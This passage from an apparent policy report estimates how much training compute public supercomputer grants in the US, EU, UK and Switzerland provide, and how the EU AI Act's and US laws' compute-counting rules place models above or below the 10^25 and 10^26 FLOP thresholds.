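| 400 billion | 4.2 trillion | 7.9 trillion |

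To reach 10^25 FLOP, an 8-billion-parameter model would need far more text than anyone is likely to use, whatever the size of the grant. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 24 trillion tokens, 60% more than Apertus 70B was trained on. Only the 400-billion-parameter model could plausibly cross the line, but repeating Meta's training run for its 405-billion-parameter Llama, which used 15.6 trillion tokens, would take twice the FLOP in AuroraGPT's award.

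The award also has to cover a series of models, evaluation, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. If the team gave half its hours to one 400-billion-parameter model, that model would finish at about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 line. If it continued training a model begun on the 2025 award, the two awards together would provide 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. INCITE's description is consistent with either plan, and the award alone does not show that Argonne has trained or will train a model past 10^25 FLOP.

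### Smaller AI projects on the same machines

The clinical language-model project led by Silvia Crivelli at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will run out of data before it runs out of granted hours. Her team has already trained models of 1.62 billion and 13.6 billion parameters on the health records of US veterans. These models can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, while an average patient history commonly exceeds 126,000. The new award is for a 100-billion-parameter model that can handle long histories.

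Such a model takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token by the architecture formula. The records cover millions of veterans. If the team had five million histories of 126,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the award. Long histories add attention arithmetic that the formula leaves out, and the team could train on the records several times, but the total could not reach 10^25 FLOP. The model would probably pass the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Any legal effect would depend on the model's release, which seems unlikely because it is trained on patient records.

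Daniel Jacobson's team at Oak Ridge will fine-tune Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, on networks of genes and proteins and then apply reinforcement learning. The award's 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP is small beside 10^25, but the relevant EU threshold is the one for modified models, which is a third of the original model's training compute. If that compute is unknown, the Commission substitutes fixed thresholds. The award is more than 40 times the one for ordinary general-purpose models and less than half the one for models with systemic risk. The team would therefore learn much more from Maverick's training compute than from the grant's share of 10^25.

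The genome project, led by Azton Wells at Argonne, is for a language model that reads and predicts DNA. A model that writes only DNA sequences would normally fall outside the Commission's definition of a general-purpose model, whatever its size. The award provides about 25 times the compute threshold for biological models in the revoked 2023 executive order.

In the fact sheet for another Oak Ridge project, on turbulence, Pei Zhang's team reports that its AI model code ran at 1.1 exaFLOP/s on 32,768 of Frontier's GPUs. A GPU here is one die, so that is 33.6 TFLOP/s per die, or 18% of the BF16 peak. The sheet does not give the number format, and the figure comes from a speed demonstration rather than a months-long run. But it is close to the 15% from LUMI, which has the same AMD modules, so the Frontier rows in the table are probably too high by about a factor of two. At 15%, reaching 10^25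 FLOP on Frontier takes 12 million node-hours, more than eight times the largest award for 2026.

Some awards come with no GPU-hours or node-hours to convert. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy had announced 278 team awards, involving 342 institutions, under its Genesis Mission, an AI program for science. The teams get access to a shared platform that includes AI models and supercomputers. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million investment in nuclear energy. Dividing that sum by a price per GPU-hour would not give a meaningful estimate of compute, since the money also pays for people and for work unrelated to training.

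### The Swiss AI Initiative's 10 million GPU-hours

EPFL and ETH Zurich lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops the Apertus models. According to the launch announcement for *Apertus*, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre invested more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps in the work. Alps has GH200 units, so the reference conversion applies directly:

10 × 10^6 × 1.25 × 10^18 ≈ 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

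At 20–50% utilization, the range is 7.1 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In theory, the grant could train one model with a quarter more compute than the EU threshold.

The announcement divides the granted GPU-hours between the language model and research on other models for specific fields. Training Apertus 70B took between 6 million and about 8.85 million GPU-hours and used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. At its published speed of 6,960 tokens per second per GPU, that works out to about 600,000 GPU-hours and 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Together, the two models used between 66% and 95% of a 10-million-hour grant, and the remainder had to cover everything else.

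Even if the centre had put all 10 million GPU-hours into one model, the model might not have crossed the 10^25 FLOP line. Crossing it would have required an average of 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 28% of peak. Apertus 70B achieved 1.05 × 10^18 while it was training, but its developers' forecast, which includes overheads, works out to 7.1 × 10^17. At that rate the whole grant would have produced 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 30% below the line.

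At its largest, the Apertus 70B run used less than 40% of Alps, according to the GPU counts that Schlag, a co-lead of the project, gives in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*. The centre could have run it on more GPUs or for longer.

The next version of Apertus would start closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because any further training of Apertus 1.5 70B by the same developers adds to the model's existing total of about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching the threshold would take another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about two more training rounds the size of the one for Apertus 1.5. At the 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour of that round's main stages, this would take about 4 million GPU-hours.

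A grant of 4 million H100-class GPU-hours looks safe for a model trained from scratch, which needs about 8 million at 35% utilisation to reach 10^25 FLOP. The same grant would be enough to take Apertus over that line. This would matter more for Apertus than for many projects, because its developers publish it under a permissive open-source licence and the EU's open-source exemptions stop at that threshold.

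### Awards in the EU, the UK and US universities

The best-known EU prize for AI training time provided well under 10^25 FLOP. In 2024 the Large AI Grand Challenge gave four European companies 2 million GPU-hours each on either LUMI or Leonardo, two EuroHPC machines. On LUMI, 2 million module-hours come to 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP (5.5 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24), about a tenth of 10^25 and a hundredth of 10^26. On Leonardo, which has A100s, the figure is 7.9 × 10^23 (4.5 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24). Using all four prizes to train one model would have reached only 3 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

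However, any of the four companies could easily have passed 10^23 FLOP, as the developers of EuroLLM-22B did with EuroHPC grants. Even at the 15% recorded on LUMI, one prize provides about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. European projects of this size need to consider the duties for general-purpose models long before they need to consider systemic risk.

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, the size used as an example in its accounting guide, provides 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 800 such awards. Dawn has 1,024 of the Intel GPUs used in Aurora. A project that had all of them for a year would get 9 million GPU-hours, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold.

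For US university researchers, the size of the available machines sets the limit. ACCESS, the National Science Foundation's credit program, and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) both offer time on DeltaAI, which has 608 GH200 GPUs. Using all of them for a year would provide 5.3 million GPU-hours, or 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% of peak BF16 throughput and 9.5 × 10^24 at 50%. At those rates, no DeltaAI award could take a new model past 10^25 FLOP within a year.

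Actual awards are far smaller. ACCESS caps its second-largest class of award at 3 million credits. At the University of Michigan's example rate for DeltaAI, that is 21,000 GPU-hours, or 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A project would need about four times as much to reach even the 10^23 line.

### Whole machines for a year

The next table shows how much training compute each machine could deliver in a year if it ran a single training job on all its accelerators without stopping. These totals are upper bounds for any one-year grant at the stated utilization. Aurora has 10,624 nodes, and JUPITER, at the Jülich centre in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 units.

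| Machine | Accelerators | FLOP in a year at 35% | Range at 20–50% | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 3.4–8.4 × 10^26 | 6 | 62 |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 GH200 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.5–3.7 × 10^26 | 14 | 140 |
| Frontier | 39,424 MI250X modules | 1.7 × 10^26 | 0.95–2.4 × 10^26 | 22 | 220 |
| Alps | 10,752 GH200 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.67–1.7 × 10^26 | 31 | 310 |
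| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.4–8.5 × 10^25 | 61 | 610 |
| LUMI | 11,912 MI250X modules | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.9–7.2 × 10^25 | 72 | 720 |
| Dawn | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 0.54–1.4 × 10^25 | 385 | 3,850 |

Four machines pass 10^26 FLOP within a year at 35%, but the results for Frontier and Alps depend on that assumption. At 15%, a full year of Frontier gives 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Alps has about 94 million GPU-hours in a year. At the best rate the Apertus developers achieved on a 70B model, those hours give 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the US states' line. At the rate of the Apertus 1.5 campaign, they give 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

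JUPITER and Isambard-AI use the same chip as Alps, so similar caution applies. At Alps's 5.6 × 10^17 to 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, a year on JUPITER yields 1.2 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a year on Isambard-AI yields 2.7 to 5.0 × 10^25. JUPITER is the only European machine on the list that would still pass 10^26 at the bottom of that range, and it would take about ten months. Speed per GPU also falls as a job grows, and neither Apertus campaign used more than 4,096 GPUs.

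Maintenance and failures also prevent a centre from allocating every hour of the year. Frontier's 9,856 nodes would provide 86 million node-hours if they ran all year. For the 2026–27 ALCC round, the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers about 20 million node-hours on Frontier, 16 million on Aurora, 1 million on Polaris and 1.25 million on Perlmutter's GPU nodes. ALCC receives at most 30% of the allocatable time, so Frontier must have at least 67 million node-hours to allocate. The same calculation for Aurora gives at least 53 million of a theoretical 93 million.

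Each program's total shows how far away the 10^26 line is. The 2026 INCITE fact sheets list a total of at least 29 million node-hours on Aurora and 38 million on Frontier.

| Program's total on one machine | Node-hours | FLOP at 35% | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE 2026, Aurora | At least 29 million | 1.8 × 10^26 | 184% |
| ALCC 2026–27, Aurora | 16 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 101% |
| INCITE 2026, Frontier | At least 38 million | 7.3 × 10^25 | 73% |
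| ALCC 2026–27, Frontier | 20 million | 3.9 × 10^25 | 39% |
| ALCC 2026–27, Perlmutter GPU nodes | 1.25 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2% |
| ALCC 2026–27, Polaris | 1 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2% |

Training one model with 10^26 FLOP would use up ALCC's entire Aurora allocation, or more than half of the Aurora time that INCITE divides among about three dozen projects. INCITE's entire Frontier allocation would not be enough.

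### Machines announced but not yet proven

The machines above are running and have user guides or published results. The figures for the next group come from announcements, so chip counts and opening dates can change before delivery.

In October 2025, the Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced two machines for Argonne that would use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Equinox was to have 10,000 GPUs and open in the first half of 2026, and Solstice was to have 100,000, with no firm date. The European Commission plans AI gigafactories, which are large public-private computing sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, but its 2025 plan did not specify which chip. NERSC's next machine, Doudna, is to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, from late 2026. The 2025 announcement did not include the number of GPUs, so it is not enough to calculate Doudna's FLOP.

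| Planned system | Accelerators announced | FLOP in a year at 35% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Blackwell | 2.8 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| One EU AI gigafactory, H100-class chips | About 100,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| One EU AI gigafactory, Blackwell-class chips | About 100,000 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
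| Doudna, NERSC | Not given in the 2025 announcement | Unknown | Unknown |

The 20% column is more realistic for Blackwell, since the few published runs on that chip reached 18–26% of its BF16 peak. Even at 20%, Equinox would perform about as many FLOP in a year as Alps does at 35%, or somewhat more, with fewer GPUs. Solstice would perform nearly three times as many as Aurora and could reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days.

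These are hardware capacities, and the public may get only part of them. Solstice and the gigafactories both involve private partners who expect to use the machines. No one could estimate the largest possible award on either without knowing how many hours its grant program would open to outside researchers.

### What it would take to reach 10^26 with a grant

For 2027, INCITE again offers up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. It expects to award 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. Applicants who want more than 2 million must be "very explicit about their needs". On Aurora, 2 million node-hours yield 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilization and exceed 10^25 at any utilization above 28%. On Frontier, they yield 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% and about 1.7 × 10^24 at 15%.

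Two million node-hours is a convenient threshold for review. Applicants who request more than that already have to explain what they will do with the time, so the program could ask for the planned number of parameters and tokens in the same document. A smaller Aurora project that trains a single model could cross the EU line only with at least 1.1 million node-hours, and at 1.1 million it would need 50% utilization.

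Awards that can reach 10^25 FLOP today therefore come from INCITE and ALCC, for projects with at least 1.6 million Aurora node-hours, and from the Swiss centre, for about 8 million GPU-hours on Alps. JUPITER and Isambard-AI have enough capacity for an award of the Swiss size, which would take 4% of JUPITER's yearly GPU-hours or 17% of Isambard-AI's. A centre with a few thousand H100-class GPUs could also give one if it committed most of the machine for several months.

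Reaching the 10^26 line takes about 16 million Aurora node-hours, over five times AuroraGPT's award and eight times the top of INCITE's usual range. INCITE accepts proposals for up to three years, but three years at AuroraGPT's 2026 level would yield only 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 35%. On Alps, 10^26 takes 80 million GPU-hours, or 85% of the machine's GPU-hours for a year. A program that granted enough time to reach 10^26 on today's machines would have to turn away most of its other users.

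New hardware could let a project reach 10^26 FLOP without any such choice. AuroraGPT's 3 million node-hours are 3.2% of Aurora's theoretical capacity for a year. The same share of Solstice, at 100,000 GPUs, would be 28 million GPU-hours, or 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilization and 8.9 × 10^25 at 35%. Training in FP8, if it ran 1.5 times as fast, would raise these figures to 7.6 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. If the Department of Energy builds Solstice at the announced size and divides its time the way it divides Aurora's, an ordinary large award to a language-model project could cross the US states' threshold.

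## Why can the same grant put a model above or below a legal line?

A grant gives a project hours on a machine, but the law counts the operations behind one model. Some of the work done on a grant does not count toward the model's legal total, and part of that total can come from work done outside the grant. A project with 5 million reference GPU-hours, or about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, can produce a model with a total of 2.5 × 10^24 or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's counting rules, depending on how it uses the hours. Those totals are on opposite sides of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

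### What the Commission counts

Recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative training compute as the computation that goes into making a model more capable before its release, and gives fine-tuning, pre-training and the writing of synthetic data as examples. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission generalizes this to say that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and lists particular cases.

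| Work | Counts toward 10^25? | Reason or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes | This holds for every model |
| Generating synthetic data (training examples written by a model) that stays private | Yes | Samples that the developers throw away count too |
| Training the existing weights (parameter values) that a model starts from or merges | Yes | The new model contains the result |
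| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Providers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) | No | They measure capabilities without adding to them |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Only the lessons that people learned carry over |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which a model learns from another's outputs | No | Listed as an exclusion |
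| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No | Listed as an exclusion |
| Recomputed activations | No | They only save memory |

The Commission notes that the exclusions may change as technology does. The exclusions also leave gaps. For example, the annex excludes the compute used to train a reward model but does not mention the compute used to run it. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research service, would exclude the training compute and count the compute used to run the model. The Commission's general rule also supports counting the latter, since the reward model's scores shape the final parameters.

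A project that estimates its compute from the chips' counters should subtract recomputed work, which is a quarter of the counted operations if the project recomputes every forward pass.

When it applies the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. If a project has 100,000 reference GPU-hours, or 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, and uses half of them to generate private training data, its direct total is 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the threshold, even though the cumulative total is above it.

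### What the US laws count

California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has passed it. The federal FRONTIER Act would similarly count later substantial modifications.

Neither text has a list of exclusions like the Commission's. Failed experiments probably don't count under either, since they did not train the model in question. Synthetic data is harder to classify. California's wording should cover answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, because they are part of that process, but it does not mention a separate dataset written in advance. The revoked 2023 executive order did not count synthetic data generation, according to Epoch AI.

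It is also unclear whether a developer that starts from someone else's weights must add the original developer's compute to its own. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, dealt with this by setting a second threshold for further development of a model the bill already covered.

These gaps hardly matter for a grant of 5 million GPU-hours, which comes to 6% of the US threshold. They could matter only if the project continued training a model that had already been trained with about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

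### Three ways to spend 5 million GPU-hours

Suppose a project trains a new model from scratch and spends 60% of its hours on the final run. The other 40% goes to trial runs, comparisons of training settings and evaluation. The final run takes 3 million GPU-hours, so the model's total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of 10^25.

A 60% share for the training run is plausible. Pre-training took about 70% of the cluster time for Olmo 3 32B, but the logged training of the Apertus 1.5 models took only 2 million of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to that project. The run needs 8 million reference GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the grant would have to be about 13 million hours if 60% went to the run, and 36 million at the Apertus share.

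Experiments stay out of the total only if the team discards their results. If the team continues training from a trial run's checkpoint, the compute used for that trial counts toward the total. A trial of 500,000 GPU-hours adds 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Now suppose that a group downloads Apertus 70B, which carries 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP from its original training, and spends the whole grant on continuing to train it. By the architecture formula, the grant pays for nearly 15 trillion more tokens, about as many as the Swiss developers used. The inherited compute counts too, so the total is

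6.74 × 10^24 + 6.2 × 10^24 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the threshold, although the grant alone is less than two thirds of it. A grant of 2.6 million GPU-hours would have been enough.

In a third project, the team uses 3 million GPU-hours to have a model write training examples and 2 million to train a new model on the ones it keeps. The examples stay private, so at the reference rate all 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP count. If the team had published the dataset, only the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training would count. The guidelines don't specify when the data must become public, or whether the exclusion for public data covers data a provider generated itself. A team that wants to rely on the exclusion should ask the AI Office.

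The reference rate is too high for this work because models generate text slowly. At 10% of peak, 3 million GPU-hours of text generation come to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.7 × 10^24, and the private-data total drops to 3.6 × 10^24.

Combining the second and third projects gives the closest result. If the team continues training Apertus 70B for 2 million GPU-hours on data that took 3 million GPU-hours to generate, the reference rate gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP with private data and 9.2 × 10^24 with public data, even though the hours, chips and finished model are the same.

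| Use of 5 million reference GPU-hours | Total under the Commission's rules, FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on a new model, 40% on experiments | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% |
| 60% on writing private data, 40% on a new model | 6.2 × 10^24 | 62% |
| The same, with public data | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| All on continuing Apertus 70B | 1.3 × 10^25 | 130% |
| 60% on writing private data, 40% on continuing Apertus 70B | 1.3 × 10^25 | 130% |
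| The same, with public data | 9.2 × 10^24 | 92% |

### How much synthetic data can add

The share of compute that goes into writing data depends on how much of it the developers keep. If the writing model is the same size as the model in training, and the developers keep a fraction k of the tokens and train on them once, the 2 × parameters FLOP for writing a token and the 6 × parameters for training on it give a cost per training token of

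(2 / k + 6) × parameters

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, so k is 0.1 and each training token takes 26 × parameters FLOP. The architecture formula gives 6 × parameters per training token, less than a quarter of the legal total.

Published estimates of the compute used to generate training data vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft language model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and considers that an extreme case. The proportion was far higher for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search to choose each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took 10^11, so counting only the training would miss 99.8% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero isn't a general-purpose model, but reinforcement learning for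 language models also spends compute on generating samples that are used for one model.

Erben and colleagues would count those samples because they depend on the model's current state and have little use elsewhere. They recommend excluding synthetic data that other projects could reuse, which they compare to text written by people. Under their approach, the team that writes a dataset and then trains a new model on it totals 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP whether or not it publishes the data. They acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital.

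Some of the compute may not appear in the grant's accounts. Phi-4's developers, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training material. A grant holder who does the same through a commercial service must count the operations used to generate the data if that data is private, and must estimate them without access to the provider's machines. The model's legal total can therefore exceed the grant's FLOP, even when the project trains from scratch.

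### Modifying another provider's model

When the original developer continues training its own model, every operation adds to that model's total. Another group that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third rule as an indicative test of whether a change is significant.

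The European Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute so that the rule applies equally to large and small models. Training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, and the number of parameters usually stays the same, so a group passes the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If it trains only a small part of the model and freezes the rest, each token takes about four operations per parameter instead of six, by Erben and colleagues' count. The group must then train on more than half as many tokens as the original developer to pass the threshold.

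| Original model | Its training compute, FLOP | One third, FLOP | Reference GPU-hours to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 600 million parameters in the Commission's annex | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^22 | 35,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 880,000 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 10 million |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 27,000 |
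| Compute unknown, systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million |

A small grant spent on a large open model therefore almost never makes its holder a provider. With 100,000 GPU-hours, a group could train Llama 3.1 405B on about 51 billion more tokens, using 1% of the compute needed to pass the threshold. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same grant would provide nearly three times the compute needed, so ranking grants by size wouldn't show which ones cross the line.

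The last two rows apply when the group neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it. If nobody could estimate the compute behind Apertus 70B, the threshold for modifying it would fall from 2.2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 67. When developers publish their parameter and token counts, later users can avoid this lower threshold by estimating the compute with the architecture formula.

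According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a group that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

Under the one-third rule, the group that uses 5 million GPU-hours to modify Apertus 70B becomes a provider because it exceeds a third of the original compute. Under the rule on inherited weights, the original compute also counts towards its model's total, which puts the model above 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines give no example of this case, but this is the most natural reading of them. A smaller modification can put a model above 10^25 without making the group that modified it a provider. Apertus 1.5 70B is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP short of 10^25, and a third of its compute is 2.6 × 10^24, so this would happen if an outside group used between 1.8 and 2.1 million reference GPU-hours on it. The Swiss developers would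 not be responsible for the modified model either, since the work was not done on their behalf.

This gap exists whenever the original model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because only then can adding a third more compute take it past the threshold. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

### Whether the count still follows capability

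The EU uses training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team argue in an essay that this connection has been weakening. Pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act, and developers have since shifted more effort to other methods.

Some operations add much more capability than others. OpenAI gave o1 extra training in step-by-step reasoning, probably starting from GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the added training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not published the figures, and o1 also spends more compute on each answer.

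DeepSeek's R1-Zero model improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. A fifth of DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 530,000 reference GPU-hours. An outside group that did the same to the open weights would stay below the one-third threshold, so a very large change in mathematical ability would count as a minor modification under the indicative test. A reviewer would also have little reason to examine an award of half a million GPU-hours closely, since it is about 7% of what a new model needs to reach 10^25 FLOP.

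A test based on behaviour would suit modified models better than one based on compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's capabilities or its individual answers before and after the change, with compute and data use as substitutes. But this comparison requires the finished model, which does not exist yet when a centre awards the hours.

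Epoch AI also objects that the count leaves out compute that affects the model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Under the Commission's rules, if a project used 3 million GPU-hours to train a teacher and 2 million to train a student, the teacher's training would not count toward the student's total. The teacher would have its own total if the project released it.

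The remaining objection is that a model does better when it can run code or search the web. That gain involves no training compute, so it doesn't depend on the size of the training grant.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made a broader case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she argues that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, that 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have no clear scientific basis, and that fixed thresholds quickly go out of date. If she is right, a grant of a given size is enough to train a more capable model each year, while the grant's share of the threshold stays the same. Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, so the threshold does not have to cover every capable one. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 FLOP,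 so that it covers only the most advanced models. None of the projects with 5 million GPU-hours described above would come close to that level.

### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues also think the current count is too narrow, but they want to extend it instead of replacing it. They would count all the technical compute a developer uses to develop the final system, including discarded branches, recomputed activations and the training of teacher models. They worry that developers who want a low total will move work into whatever category the rules exclude, and distillation is their main example. The Commission's final guidelines exclude teacher models, although Casper and colleagues say the 2025 consultation draft counted them.

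Under this proposal, developers could leave two main kinds of compute out of the count. The first is compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The second is compute used to create open resources that the developer obtained for free, because anyone can start from those. To stop developers from avoiding the count by publishing their own half-finished work, regulators could still include anything the developer itself released within, for example, the previous six months.

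| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded experiments | No | No | Yes |
| Writing private, reusable synthetic data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training a distillation teacher | No | Usually not | Yes, unless it is a free open model |
| Another developer's open weights | Yes | Largest model only, when several are combined into a mixture of experts | No |
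| Fine-tuning only for safety | Yes | Yes | No |

No approach is always the strictest. Casper and colleagues' total is 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP in every row of the table of projects above, assuming that the team wrote its data recently. The Commission's total is lower, at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for the project that spends 40% of its grant on experiments, but twice as high as theirs for the group that continues Apertus 70B. With Casper and colleagues' approach, a computing centre could read a model's total almost directly from the grant, which is a practical advantage.

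If failed experiments count toward the total, two identical models could have different totals because one team made more mistakes. Research groups training their first large model would look closer to the threshold than experienced companies. Excluding failed experiments seems fairer for public grants, but there is a stronger case for counting a private teacher model's compute, because the teacher's abilities pass into the student.

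### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend the thresholds on narrower grounds. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but argue that regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. In their view, evaluations of the models should then determine what safeguards they need. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes compute as one of several possible triggers for testing capabilities directly. Epoch AI also accepts that the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest training budgets.

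Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most 14%, in the cases they knew of. But within a year, DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Heim and other researchers then advised the Commission to count every operation that directly updates the parameters. If only pre-training counts, an award of 530,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning would add nothing to a model's total.

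Grant size works well as a filter for a computing centre, which only has to decide which projects to ask for details. An error of a factor of two either way means a few extra emails. Besides asking about chips and number formats, the centre should ask which weights the project will start from, because the compute used to train those weights can more than double the model's total and isn't reflected in the size of the grant.

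The argument is weaker for the grant holder, who has EU duties as soon as the model passes 10^25 FLOP. A holder whose total falls between about 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP should determine whether the compute behind its starting weights and synthetic data counts before the run, while it can still change the plan.

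## How can an estimate be checked against a machine's records?

A computing centre's accounts record a project's GPU-hours almost exactly, but not how much arithmetic the GPUs did in that time. A reviewer can estimate the arithmetic from the GPUs' performance counters, from their power draw, or from the finished model's size and token count. These estimates are typically 10–40% off, but in one of the European Commission's examples, two estimates for what is probably the same model differ by a factor of ten.

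### From the grant request to the finished model

Suppose a project requests 5 million H100-hours to train a language model from scratch. The table uses invented figures to show how the estimate changes as records accumulate.

| Record | What the reviewer learns | Estimate for the model, FLOP | Main errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant request | 5 million H100-hours, for a language model | 6.2 × 10^24 (3.6–8.9 × 10^24) | Utilization, and the share of hours spent on this model |
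| Scheduler accounts | 3 million of the hours went to jobs on 1,024 GPUs | 3.7 × 10^24 (2.1–5.3 × 10^24) | Utilization, and which jobs trained the released model |
| Performance counters | Tensor Cores were active 36% of the time | About 3.8 × 10^24 | Number format, repeated work, other programs |
| Power readings | Energy used above idle level | Depends on test runs on the same chips | Energy per operation |
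| Model's size and tokens | 40 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^24 | Attention, private synthetic data, inherited weights |

The final estimate is half the original, mostly because 2 million hours went to smaller jobs, such as experiments. The token count implies that the large jobs ran at 29% of the BF16 peak. The total from the counters is 23% higher, and recomputed activations could explain the whole difference.

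A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to nodes, records how many nodes each job held and for how long. These records suit the hardware formula well, because the European Commission tells providers to calculate each period separately and add the results when the number of GPUs changes during a run. The reviewer should add up elapsed hours instead of hours charged, since discounts and priority rates change the charge but not the amount of computation. A centre's records omit work done at other centres, and usually only the project team can identify which jobs trained the released model.

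A grant request comes too early for a precise estimate. Erben and colleagues expect developers to have reliable estimates two to six weeks before training, after test runs. They expect high confidence only in the last two weeks, when developers have fixed the configuration and committed the machine time. By then a developer should know the utilization measured in tests, the expected hardware failure rate, and the shortest and longest likely duration. A centre could ask for these figures before it lets a large run begin.

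### The Commission's 30% margin

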